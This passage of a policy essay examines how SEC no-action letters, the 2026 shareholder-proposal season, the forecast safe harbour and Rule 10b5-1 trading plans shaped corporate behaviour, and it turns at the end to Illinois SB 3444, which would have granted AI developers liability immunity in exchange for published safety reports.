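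Each firm had asked a reasonable question about its own business. The answers also affected every listed company and the people whose savings the investment advisers managed, but neither group took part in the correspondence. If staff had asked how much influence proxy advisers should have over corporate elections, they would have needed evidence from both groups. Daniel Gallagher, a commissioner from 2011 to 2015, complained that the letters had given proxy advisers too much power. He probably overstated the letters' effect, because the 2003 rule had already created demand for outside recommendations.

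Staff withdrew both letters in September 2018, before a public discussion of shareholder voting. The rule stayed in force, so investment advisers could keep buying the recommendations, but they were less certain how to check for conflicts. The Commission published its own guidance the following year.

### Secret law

In her 2019 speech *SECret Garden*, Commissioner Hester Peirce complained that staff guidance had produced a body of secret law. Much of her criticism was about advice that staff give out of public view. She also objected to firms having to treat staff positions as binding when the commissioners had never voted on them.

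The bond letters support her complaint. Any lawyer could read the Salomon letter, but only well-connected ones knew about the oral exceptions for lower-rated bonds. Haag and Keller describe law firms that write up telephone advice from the SEC and circulate the notes to hundreds of their own lawyers. Before 1970, the letters also circulated privately. Specialists exchanged their collections, and Lockhart noted that the lawyers who most needed guidance generally could not see them.

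Publication was supposed to fix this. The Administrative Conference's *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act of 1933* (1970) recommended that staff publish their letters with reasons, and that the Commission turn its settled positions into rules wherever it could. Malcolm Mason dissented, predicting that staff who had to write for future readers would become cautious and that people who needed quick, informal help would no longer get it. An SEC speaker conceded that year that this might happen, but thought the agency could guard against it. The later spread of telephone advice suggests that Mason was partly right, since some informal help moved to a channel the public can't see.

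The best reply to Peirce is that letters let a regulator learn before it writes a rule. The SEC had answered thousands of questions about privately acquired stock by the time it adopted Rule 144 in 1972, so it had much more experience to draw on than if it had written the rule decades earlier. The rule replaced guesses about a shareholder's intentions with objective conditions for resale, and staff stopped issuing no-action letters on newly acquired stock covered by the rule.

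This argument works less well for bond offers. Staff knew by the end of 1986 that five banks wanted the same relief for the same reason, which was probably enough to justify amending the rule. The Commission would normally have had to publish a proposed amendment and invite comments, so bondholders could have objected. Letters were quicker and easier to adjust, but they let the staff choose whom to consult.

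### Why withdrawal is hard

Firms build businesses around no-action letters, which can make the letters hard to withdraw, even though each is formally only a statement of what staff intend to recommend. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dealt with this problem in *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), a case about the prediction market PredictIt.

PredictIt lets people trade contracts that pay out if a political event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. In 2014 staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sent a no-action letter to Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. The letter allowed the university to run the market for research without registering it, on conditions that included limits of 5,000 traders per contract and $850 per trader in each contract. In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, writing that the university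 had not kept to its terms but not explaining how. They said trading should end by February 2023, although some of the contracts concerned the 2024 presidential election.

Traders, academics and the company that operated the market sued the CFTC, which argued that courts could not review such a decision because staff had merely changed their minds about recommending enforcement. Two of the three judges disagreed. They treated the letter as a form of permission, held that its withdrawal had legal consequences, and found that the CFTC had probably acted arbitrarily by not giving adequate reasons. The court ordered a preliminary injunction that kept the market open.

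Under the judgment, an agency can still withdraw a no-action letter if it properly explains why. But it may have to document the firm's violations, consider the people who relied on the letter and give them time to adjust, none of which it had to do when it granted the request. The judgment came at an early stage of the case and binds federal courts in only three states.

An agency can prepare for this when it writes the letter by setting an end date or stating what would cause a withdrawal. In the 2026 bond order, the SEC reserved the right to modify or withdraw the exemption if new issues come to its attention. Agency staff can also stop answering a whole category of requests, as SEC staff did in November 2025 for most disputes over shareholder proposals.

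## What companies did when the SEC stopped giving comfort

In November 2025, SEC staff stopped answering requests from companies that wanted to keep a shareholder's proposal off the ballot at their annual meeting. Staff had ruled on such requests for decades, so the 2026 proxy season gives some evidence of how firms act when an authority stops answering them. Companies filed far fewer notices of plans to exclude a proposal, but they excluded about the same share of proposals as before.

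### The shareholder proposal rule

Before its annual meeting, a public company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which lists the matters for a vote and lets them vote without attending. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, whose first version dates from 1942, a shareholder can put a proposal of up to 500 words in that document at the company's expense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), holding $2,000 of shares for three years is enough to qualify, as is holding $25,000 for one. Nearly all proposals are requests, which a board can legally ignore even if they win a majority.

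A company may exclude a shareholder proposal for a procedural defect, such as late filing, or on any of 13 substantive grounds. One of the most important grounds is that the proposal concerns the company's "ordinary business", which managers should decide. Since 1976 the SEC has made an exception for proposals that raise significant policy questions, and its staff have had to judge which proposals qualify.

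A company that plans to exclude a shareholder's proposal must notify the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before filing its proxy statement. It must show that the rule allows the exclusion, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. In practice, companies attached a no-action request to the notice, and both sides usually treated the staff's reply as final. Staff granted about 56% of requests in the 2023 season and more than two-thirds in 2024 (Gerber 2024, *Shareholder Proposal No-Action Requests in the 2024 Proxy Season*).

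### Apple, Disney and artificial intelligence

In 2023 the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which belong to a trade union federation's investment arm, asked Apple to publish a report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's lawyers asked SEC staff to agree that the company could exclude the proposal as ordinary business. They argued that AI was integral to virtually every Apple product, so the report could cover almost anything the company did. Staff had let other companies exclude proposals about smart meters and fuel cells because these concerned a company's choice of technology, and the lawyers said AI was the latest example of such a choice. They cited press releases from the 1980s to show that automation was not new.

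Apple's lawyers listed operations that the proposed report on the company's AI use might have to cover, including supply chains and financial planning. A footnote said the list did not mean Apple was using AI in any of them. Apple could therefore seek an official answer about the report without telling the SEC staff how it used AI. This was legitimate because the legal question depended on the wording of the proposal.

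On 3 January the staff of the SEC (2024) refused, writing that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company", and gave no further reasons. Disney made the same ordinary-business argument against a similar proposal, which also asked about the board's oversight of AI. Staff rejected that argument too, according to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024).

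The refusals gave shareholders a vote but did not make either company disclose anything. Apple's shareholders voted the proposal down that February, as *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024) reports. In *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Zepralka, Perry and colleagues count 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. On average, about 90% reached a vote each year. None had won a majority, and median support in 2026 was about 10%.

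### Letters based on the company's own word

On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would not respond to most requests for the season running to 30 September 2026. They cited the backlog of other filings after a long government shutdown and the guidance already available to companies and shareholders (SEC, 2025). They would still answer only those requests in which a company argued that state law made the proposal an improper subject for a shareholder vote.

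Companies could get a "no-objection" letter on the other grounds. The company or its lawyer had to give an "unqualified representation" that the company had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. Staff would then reply that, "based solely on" this representation, they would not object. No-action letters, by contrast, had reflected the staff's own reading of the proposal and both sides' arguments.

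Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 exclusion notices in 2026. Companies withdrew 18 and sought no reply to another 15. The other 158 all received no-objection letters, so staff evidently refused nobody who asked in the right form. The letters were easy to get but added little protection, because the SEC very rarely took enforcement action over excluded proposals anyway, and a judge had little reason to defer to a letter that repeated the company's own opinion.

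### Four counts of the 2026 season

*Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, by Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff of the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, is one of the fullest accounts of the season. It reports that exclusion notices fell by 48.5% from 2025, while proposals that went to a vote fell by only about 12.4%. The *Proxy Season Recap* from Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, gives a similar fall in notices. Morrison's *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, published for the Society for Corporate Governance, whose members include many listed companies, shows a smaller fall. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* summarises a separate count by the Shareholder Rights Group, which campaigns for investors.

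| Source | Period covered | Exclusion notices | Proposals filed | Proposals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and colleagues, Glass Lewis | Meetings to 30 June | Down 48.5% | Down by "as much as 47%" | No total given |
| Cooley | November to 1 June | 360 to 170, down 53% | Down 15% | No total given |
| Morrison, for the Society | 1 July to 30 June | 355 to 227, down 36% | 864 to 726, down 16% | 192 to 174 |
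| Altiorem, on the Shareholder Rights Group's report | To 15 April | Over 100 fewer | Down about 20% | 197 to 155 |

The counts of notices differ partly because they start on different dates. The Society's year begins in July, so it includes requests that companies filed before the announcement, when they could still expect a proper answer. Glass Lewis left out 2026 notices from before 17 November. It mentions no similar cut-off for 2025, and if it applied none, the fall it reports is too large. Glass Lewis also left out notices that companies later withdrew. The sources must define a notice differently too, because Cooley counted more of them in seven months of the 2025 season than the Society did in twelve.

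The 47% fall in proposals filed is almost certainly wrong as a figure for the whole market. Glass Lewis took it from a season preview that the campaign group As You Sow and the consultancy Proxy Impact published in April. A 47% fall from the Society's count of 864 proposals for 2025 would leave about 458 filed in 2026, but Zepralka and colleagues found 491 that shareholders had already voted on or were about to. The other estimates, between 15% and 20%, are much more plausible.

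The Society's figures show that exclusions rose slightly, from 22% of the proposals filed to 24%. The Shareholder Rights Group found that the rate hardly changed, but it stopped counting in mid-April, before the season's later exclusions. *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026) cites a finding by the law firm Freshfields that 66% of known proposals reached the ballot, up from 59%. More proposals could have reached the ballot without a fall in exclusions if fewer shareholders withdrew theirs, which they often do after a settlement with the company.

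Notices fell much more than exclusions because a larger share of them led to exclusions. By the Society's figures, companies filed 355 letters in 2025 and excluded 192 proposals, or 54 for every 100 letters. In 2026 they excluded 77 for every 100. The SEC no longer turned requests down, so a company that filed a notice could usually exclude the proposal unless it changed its mind or a shareholder sued.

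### The lawsuits

In early 2026, shareholders filed five lawsuits over excluded proposals in about a month, and a sixth followed. They had filed fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026).

*From No‑Action to Court Action*, by Solorzano, Rutenberg and Thomas, describes how quickly some companies gave in to lawsuits. New York City pension funds sued AT&T on 17 February over a proposal on workforce diversity data. AT&T had sent a short notice that relied on a single 2021 letter to another company, and it settled within nine days by putting the proposal on the ballot. PepsiCo gave in one day after a shareholder backed by the animal rights group PETA sued. Axon, which makes police equipment, agreed to disclose its political spending policies, and in return the foundation suing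 it promised not to file similar proposals for five years.

Judges ruled in three cases. New York State's pension fund won an order requiring BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation, though the fund later withdrew the proposal. UnitedHealth won because the judge agreed that a proposal about its acquisitions was too broad and would micromanage the company. As You Sow failed to get an emergency order against the insurer Chubb, which left out the disputed proposal. Cooley reports that by 2 June three of the six cases had settled, the plaintiff had dropped one and two were pending. Hunter repeats an adviser's claim that five of the six ended well for shareholders, but four did, going by the outcomes that Holt and colleagues list.

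As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, also sued the SEC on 19 March. They argue that the November policy unlawfully relieved companies of the burden of justifying an exclusion, that the SEC gave inadequate reasons, and that it should have invited public comment first. After the season ended, Holt and colleagues described the case as ongoing. The argument about public comment has a precedent against it from the 1990s, when a federal appeals court held that the SEC did not need to consult the public before staff used a no-action letter to let companies exclude all proposals about their employment policies.

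### Whether official comfort had made companies bolder

Holt and colleagues concluded that companies were reluctant to exclude proposals without SEC backing. If so, the SEC's earlier letters had encouraged companies to exclude proposals they would otherwise have printed. But other things also changed between the two seasons.

Companies filed 44 exclusion notices in 2025 against one shareholder, Chris Mueller, because he repeatedly failed to prove that he was eligible. He filed nothing in 2026. In the Society's figures, companies challenged 39% of proposals in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Removing 44 challenged proposals from the 2025 total lowers that year's rate to about 36%, so his absence could explain a third of the drop. If companies excluded all 44, the exclusion rate for everyone else rose from about 18% to 24%, which is hard to reconcile with companies generally becoming more cautious about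 excluding proposals.

The 2025 season was also unusual. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season Preview* (2026) reports that no-action requests rose from 263 in 2024 to a record 366 in 2025. SEC staff issued guidance in February 2025 that made some proposals easier to exclude. The Society's 227 letters in 2026 look like a modest decline from 2024, and the fall in proposals could account for much of it.

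Litigation risk also rose, though this overlaps with the loss of comfort, partly because shareholders had usually accepted the staff's answer, so a favourable letter made a lawsuit unlikely. Companies behaved as though they missed that protection. Cooley found that only 33% of notices used the ordinary-business ground, which depends heavily on judgment, down from 56% a year earlier. Companies began using it and other broad grounds more often in February, but only until the first lawsuits arrived. They were also careful about whom they challenged. The share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, who files many proposals as an individual, nearly doubled.

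The old process had encouraged companies to request exclusions they might not get, because a company that was refused simply printed the proposal and had lost little except legal fees. Without staff review, a company had to be willing to defend the exclusion in court. This would explain why companies made fewer attempts to exclude proposals but went through with more of them. It suggests that staff review had emboldened companies to ask for exclusions but had also stopped some of those they requested.

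Comfort alone wasn't enough to make companies act. In October 2025 SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that a company should win if it argued, with a supporting legal opinion, that Delaware law gives shareholders no right to make non-binding proposals. By some estimates about 98% of proposals are non-binding, and staff would still give a substantive answer only on this subject. Yet the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* records that no company made such a request all season. Companies may have feared angering investors, or doubted that Delaware's courts would agree with Atkins.

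Once companies no longer had to persuade SEC staff, they gave fewer reasons for excluding proposals, citing an average of 1.54 grounds per notice, down from 1.95. The Shareholder Rights Group also considered some of the reasons weaker, judging that about 22% of ordinary-business exclusions contradicted earlier staff decisions and that for another 64% those decisions were inconclusive. *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season* (Walsh, 2026) gives the example of companies that used old letters about lobbying to exclude proposals about political donations. The group is an advocate and made these judgments itself, but the example resembles precedent erosion, with companies stretching the old letters without SEC staff.

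The episode is a poor guide to whether a firm would report a hazard that only it knows about. A shareholder who submits a proposal is notified if the company excludes it and can sue, so the company can't hide the exclusion. The chance of detection in the earlier formula is therefore close to 100%, which is why the threat of a lawsuit worked. An AI developer with an alarming test result may face a much lower chance of detection. The SEC's letters also didn't reward companies for revealing anything, so their withdrawal can't show whether a promise of protection would lead firms to disclose bad news.

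### The end of the letters

On 14 August 2026 the SEC staff indefinitely stopped responding to any request under the rule, saying that they needed the time to review other filings. This ended both the no-objection letters and the exception for state law. Companies must still send notices, but the staff will not reply to them.

Atkins had said in July that none of the "dire predictions" some people made about the season had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*. He also warned companies not to "remain lackadaisical" about using the exclusions available to them. Companies may well exclude more proposals next season, since investors hardly punished those that excluded them in 2026. Morrison cites a Skadden review which found that the vast majority of directors who chaired nominating committees at those companies still won more than 90% of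 the vote.

In September the Commission went further and proposed abolishing the rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority. McRitchie, who opposes the plan, writes in *Lobby Day* (2026) that the comment period closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. If the Commission abolishes the rule by then, companies will never have had to follow it for a full season without staff letters.

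## Securities safe harbours for company forecasts and insider trading plans

When SEC staff stopped ruling on shareholder proposals, companies had to judge for themselves whether they could exclude one. Two older protections in US securities law have always left companies and executives to judge for themselves whether they qualify. A 1995 statute protects companies whose forecasts turn out to be wrong, and an SEC rule from 2000 protects executives who sell shares under a plan they made in advance.

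### The forecast safe harbour

If a company predicts that its sales will grow by 20% and they grow by only 5%, its share price may fall and shareholders may sue, claiming that the forecast misled them. A company that expects such lawsuits may stop publishing forecasts, although investors want to know what its managers expect. Congress tried to prevent this by creating a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements", now in *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code. These statements include financial projections, management's plans and the assumptions behind them.

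A company isn't liable for a forecast if any one of these is true:

- The company identified the statement as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ.
- The forecast was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect investors.
- The shareholders cannot prove that the executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading.

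Because the safe harbour's conditions are alternatives, a company with good enough warnings is protected, on a literal reading, even if its executives knew the forecast was false. A company with no warnings is protected unless shareholders can prove that the executives knew, and proving carelessness isn't enough. The safe harbour can also end a case cheaply, because a judge can read the warnings at the start and dismiss the claim before the shareholders see any internal documents.

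The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still take action over a misleading forecast. A company loses it for three years after certain convictions or securities fraud orders. The statute also excludes forecasts in formal financial statements and those made in connection with tender offers or initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public.

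### What makes a warning meaningful

A judge who has only the published text can see whether a company listed specific risks, but not whether those were the risks that worried its managers. A company could describe 30 general dangers and leave out the one it expected to happen. To detect the omission, a court would need internal documents, and the company would then face the expensive dispute that the safe harbour was meant to prevent. A court would have the same difficulty deciding whether an AI developer's published safety report was good enough to earn the developer immunity.

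In *Asher*, a federal court confronted this problem and held that shareholders could seek evidence about whether a company's warnings were adequate, unless the warnings had identified the risk that materialised. Some commentators feared that companies would respond by publishing fewer forecasts. After about two years of this debate, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss who had been more optimistic wrote that this had not happened.

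The safe harbour excludes IPOs, which gives some idea of what happens without it. Law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that, in practice, the exclusion stops nearly all public disclosure of management projections in IPOs, which harms reasonable investors. If so, the safe harbour probably does what Congress intended and gets companies to share forecasts they would otherwise keep private. The comparison is imperfect because companies in IPOs also face stricter liability for errors in their offering documents, so their lawyers might advise silence even if the safe harbour applied.

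Additional forecasts help investors only if they are reasonably accurate. Researchers could test accuracy by comparing forecast errors before and after 1995 at companies with similar businesses. They could also check whether companies rewrite their warnings when their risks change, since a company that repeats the same list every year is probably meeting the safe harbour's warning requirement only in form.

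### Anthropic's share offering

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a proposed IPO. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In a November amendment, the company said it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall pace, not on what it had observed in its current models.

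The safe harbour does not cover this statement, because it excludes statements made "in connection with" an IPO, and a registration statement for an IPO plainly fits that description. The parallel provision for share offerings in the U.S. Code has the same exclusion. The safe harbour is also limited to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, which Anthropic presumably did not do before going public.

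Without the exclusion, Anthropic might have had an argument for protection. A prediction about AI research could be an assumption behind management's plans, even though it isn't a financial projection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as making self-improving AI the core of the company's business plan.

Anthropic may still have a weaker defence under "bespeaks caution", a doctrine courts developed under which adequate warnings can protect a forecast made without intent to deceive. According to the law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), both private and public companies can use the doctrine, and warnings that satisfy the statute will almost certainly satisfy the courts too.

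So a developer disclosed something important about its technology without the statutory protection. The threat of liability probably encouraged the disclosure, because investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its offering documents. Without the safe harbour, a company therefore has a reason to drop its optimistic projections but not its warnings.

The Anthropic example is only modest evidence that liability produces candour. Rapid AI progress is a risk to the public but also a selling point to investors, so the company had a commercial reason to mention it. A long list of risks is also not necessarily a frank one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages of risks in the original filing, but Mowshowitz thought the filing downplayed the danger quite a lot and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of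 short-term compute*, reported that an amendment had added new text on AI safety by 3 November, so Mowshowitz's criticism may fit the later versions less well.

### How trading plans protect executives

Executives receive much of their pay in shares and often want to sell some. But they regularly know important things about the company that the public doesn't, and trading while aware of such information is illegal. Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, an executive can adopt a written plan that sets the amounts, prices and dates of future sales. If the executive adopts it in good faith and without inside information, the plan is a defence to a charge of insider trading, even if he or she has learned important news by the day of the sale. Sen found that top managers made about 45% of their sales through these plans in 2006.

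The requirement to have no inside information is hard for an outsider to check, but it is easy to show that a written plan existed before the sale. Courts typically did not treat sales under a plan as suspicious, even soon after its adoption, though there were exceptions, including a 2022 case against the software company Pluralsight. The original rule set no minimum gap between adopting a plan and selling, and it let an executive hold several plans at once and cancel any of them. The Mercatus Center's *Some Challenges for Congress's Proposed Reform of Insider Trading Plans* argues that the SEC seems to have known from the start that executives could abuse the rule in these ways.

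Suppose a chief executive learns on 1 March that the company has lost a major customer. The company will announce the loss in mid-April, and its share price will drop from $40 to $32. The executive can avoid a loss of $400,000 by selling 50,000 shares before the announcement. Selling them directly would be an obvious crime. Adopting a plan on 2 March to sell them on 10 March would be just as illegal, but it would give the executive a document that looks like a valid defence.

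Cancellation is profitable even if the executive was honest when making the plan. For example, a plan might be to sell shares at $100 shortly before news that is equally likely to move the price to $80 or $120. An executive who always goes through with the sale gets $100. One who learns the news early can sell if it is bad and cancel if it is good, ending up with either $100 or shares worth $120, an average of $110. The ban on insider trading doesn't directly prohibit this, because a cancelled sale isn't a trade.

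### Evidence of abuse before 2022

Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that executives with trading plans tended to sell after their company's shares had done well and before the shares did badly. They also earned larger abnormal returns (the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements don't explain) than colleagues who traded without plans. Where companies chose to disclose that a plan had been cancelled, the share price tended to rise after the cancellation.

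*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of abuse in a much larger sample of 20,595 plans and 55,287 sales, worth $105.3 billion, between January 2016 and May 2020 (Cooley PubCo, 2021). It identified three warning signs: a short gap between adopting the plan and the first sale, a plan for only one sale, and a sale before the company announced its earnings for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 38% of the plans adopted in a given quarter had sales before that quarter's earnings announcement.

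In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* estimated that executives who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months. According to Mondaq, about 44% of the sales the newspaper reviewed, roughly 33,000, would have broken the waiting periods the SEC was then proposing.

Other research was more favourable to the old rule. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them. Another study found that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, executives profited from well-timed sales only when they sold without a plan. These findings are hard to reconcile with Jagolinzer's comparison, but they cover later years, and plans could have restrained most executives while helping a minority to cheat. The rule's defenders can also argue that executives have ordinary reasons to sell, such as buying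 a house or reducing their dependence on one company. About half of executives' sales in 2021 and 2022 went through plans, and many of those sellers probably had nothing to hide.

### The 2022 amendments

The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Company officers and directors must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before they sell, and until two business days after the company files its financial results for the quarter in which they adopted it. The law firm Jenner & Block explains that changing a plan's amount, price or timing restarts the wait. Executives generally can't have overlapping plans, and can adopt only one single-sale plan a year.

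Executives who adopt a trading plan must also certify in writing that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith. Companies must disclose in their quarterly or annual reports when executives adopt, change or cancel a plan. Executives must report a sale within two business days and tick a box if they made it under a plan.

The certificate mostly restates a condition that was already in the rule. A dishonest executive can sign it, although a false certificate may make a later prosecution easier. The waiting period removes the profit. The chief executive who adopted a plan on 2 March could not sell until the end of May, weeks after the April announcement, and would get the same $32 a share as everyone else. In the earlier formula for deciding whether to ask for a ruling, the penalty for concealment matters only if an authority finds the problem. A waiting period works even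 if nobody investigates, because it reduces the amount at stake.

A waiting period works best for news that will soon become public. An executive who knows in January that a drug trial will fail in September can still adopt a plan and start selling in the spring. *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes another gap under the old rule that a waiting period alone does not close. Executives who adopt a plan honestly can manage the company's reported earnings so that the price is high on the planned date. The SEC now requires executives to act in good faith for the whole life of the plan, which covers such conduct, but somebody still has to detect it.

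### How executives traded afterwards

*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) studies 174,634 sales by officers and directors between 2021 and 2024, comparing the periods before and after April 2023.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plan sales made within 90 days of adopting the plan | 31.1% | 1.7% |
| Share of all sales made under plans | 52.5% | 50.3% |
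| Average delay in disclosing a gift of shares | 54.8 days | 5 days |
| Stock option grants made close to financial reports | 13.1% | 9.3% |

Quick sales almost disappeared, and many executives began selling between 90 and 120 days after adopting a plan. The 31.1% figure may be too low because it comes from sales for which executives had volunteered the adoption date. Larcker and colleagues had found 58% in a different set of filings. Some of the remaining quick sales came from plans that predated the new rule, but several hundred did not, and the rule would not protect the executives who made them.

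Before the reform, share prices tended to fall after executives sold shares under their plans. After the reform, abnormal returns following plan sales were 1.9 percentage points higher over 30 days and 6.3 points higher over 180 days. On the median plan sale of about $335,000, the 180-day difference is roughly $21,000, a fair guide to how much less an executive gained from good timing. Plan sales before disappointing earnings also became 3.4 percentage points less common.

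Opponents of the reform had warned that executives would abandon plans and sell without them, but this happened only on a small scale. Kim and colleagues looked separately at "potential abusers", executives who had sold within 90 days of adopting a plan at least once before the reform. Their use of plans fell by 8.6 percentage points more than other executives' did, mainly because they made fewer plan sales. The number of their other sales stayed about the same, and those sales still tended to come before bad news. The "potential abusers" label covers executives responsible for 69% of the sales, and many of them may have done nothing wrong.

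The reform may also have had a drawback. At the companies where quick sales had been most common, share prices adjusted a little less efficiently afterwards, on a measure based on very short-term price movements. Executives who sell on private knowledge push the price towards its true value, but at the expense of whoever buys their shares.

### Did executives stop profiting?

Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales to the dates on which executives adopted their plans. They agree that executives had earned substantial abnormal returns from quick sales and single-sale plans, and that the reform closed these loopholes, but they found that executives' abnormal returns did not decline. They suggest that executives may have started to restrain themselves before the reform, and later switched to opportunistic sales that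 the new rule only just allows.

The cluster of sales just after 90 days fits the idea that executives timed their sales to only just comply with the rule, though honest executives who want to sell soon would also sell then. The evidence fits early self-policing less well, because Kim and colleagues found that the share of quick sales stayed at around 30% until the reform and then dropped at once.

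Market conditions could explain part of the disagreement. US shares fell by about 25% between January and October 2022 and rose strongly after the reform, so the periods before and after it are harder to compare. When Kim and colleagues left out the 2022 fall, the improvement in returns remained, but the drop in plan sales before disappointing earnings was no longer statistically significant. Their results were also weaker when they extended the earlier period back to 2006. Both teams could help settle the disagreement by applying each other's measures of abnormal returns to the same set of sales. Executives clearly obeyed the waiting period, but it is still much less clear how far their profits from inside information fell.

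Any fall in profits may not be due to the new rule alone. On 1 March 2023, days after the waiting period took effect, US authorities announced the first criminal case for insider trading under one of these plans. Terren Peizer, who ran the health company Ontrak, had begun selling shares three days after adopting a plan, while knowing that Ontrak was losing a major customer. He was convicted in 2024. The case showed that a sham plan had never been a real defence, but it came more than 20 years after the SEC created the safe harbour.

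Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, add that companies were under pressure to tighten their own policies throughout this period. Many companies ban trading before earnings announcements, whatever the executive knows, and require their lawyers to approve trading plans. In November 2022, before the SEC required waiting periods, one law firm was advising clients to adopt them. The improvement was greatest at companies where quick sales had been common. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule worked where it was most needed, but Honigsberg and Jackson reply that these companies also had the most room to improve their own controls.

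Company policies can't easily explain why quick sales collapsed as soon as the waiting period began. They could explain some of the change in returns, especially since returns also improved slightly after sales made without a plan, which the waiting period did not cover.

### Fast and slow disclosure

The SEC used the same reform to speed up the reporting of share gifts. An executive who donates shares to charity can deduct their value from taxable income, so backdating the gift to a day when the price was high can reduce the executive's tax bill. Executives must now report a gift within two business days. They used to have until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, which gave them time to choose a convenient date.

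Before the reform, share prices tended to rise until the reported date of a large gift and fall afterwards, as they would if executives were backdating. Kim and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared for gifts worth more than $1 million. Executives did not give away less in total, so the reform seems to have stopped the backdating without discouraging the gifts.

Companies can wait until their next quarterly or annual report to disclose that a trading plan was cancelled. Kim and colleagues found 311 cancellations disclosed between June 2023 and June 2025, on average 82 days after they happened. Share prices tended to rise after the cancellations, as they would if executives cancelled sales because they expected good news. Some executives may have had innocent reasons. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told the SEC that executives sometimes cancel a sale that would fetch a very good price,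 to avoid appearing to profit from inside information.

Companies did not have to disclose cancellations before the reform, so nobody can tell whether the new requirement made cancellations less common. Some commenters had opposed immediate disclosure because a cancelled plan might tip off sophisticated investors about a coming merger. Kim and colleagues suggest that faster disclosure might be needed to fully deter opportunistic cancellations.

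## Immunity in exchange for published safety reports

An Illinois senator proposed SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the bill, an AI developer that published two safety documents would not be liable for certain catastrophes unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Companies can already protect their forecasts in a similar way by publishing warnings, although judges often can't tell whether those warnings covered the most important risks.

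### Whom SB 3444 would have protected

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. It defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or property damage of $1 billion or more, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also come about either because somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model, acting with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a human hacker used a model to shut down a power grid, the harm would meet neither condition, and the developer would remain liable under ordinary law.

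The developer would also remain liable for smaller disasters. If a model helped somebody make a weapon that seriously injured 99 people and destroyed $900 million of property, the victims could sue the developer for carelessness. If one more person were seriously injured, none of the 100 could. Laws that limit liability for very large losses often provide another source of money for victims, but SB 3444 contained no such fund. American nuclear operators, by contrast, pay into insurance pools, which paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

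To earn the immunity, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol describing its tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and follow it until the model's release. It also had to publish a transparency report at release, summarising the test results and what it had done about any risks. The protocol had to explain how the developer would watch for harm after release, but the immunity didn't depend on the developer doing so. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially, in capabilities or risk, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

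The deemed-compliance clause treated a developer with a substantially similar protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the European Union's code of practice, or if it signed an agreement that let a US federal agency evaluate its models and release information about the results. A further clause accepted compliance with another state's similar framework.

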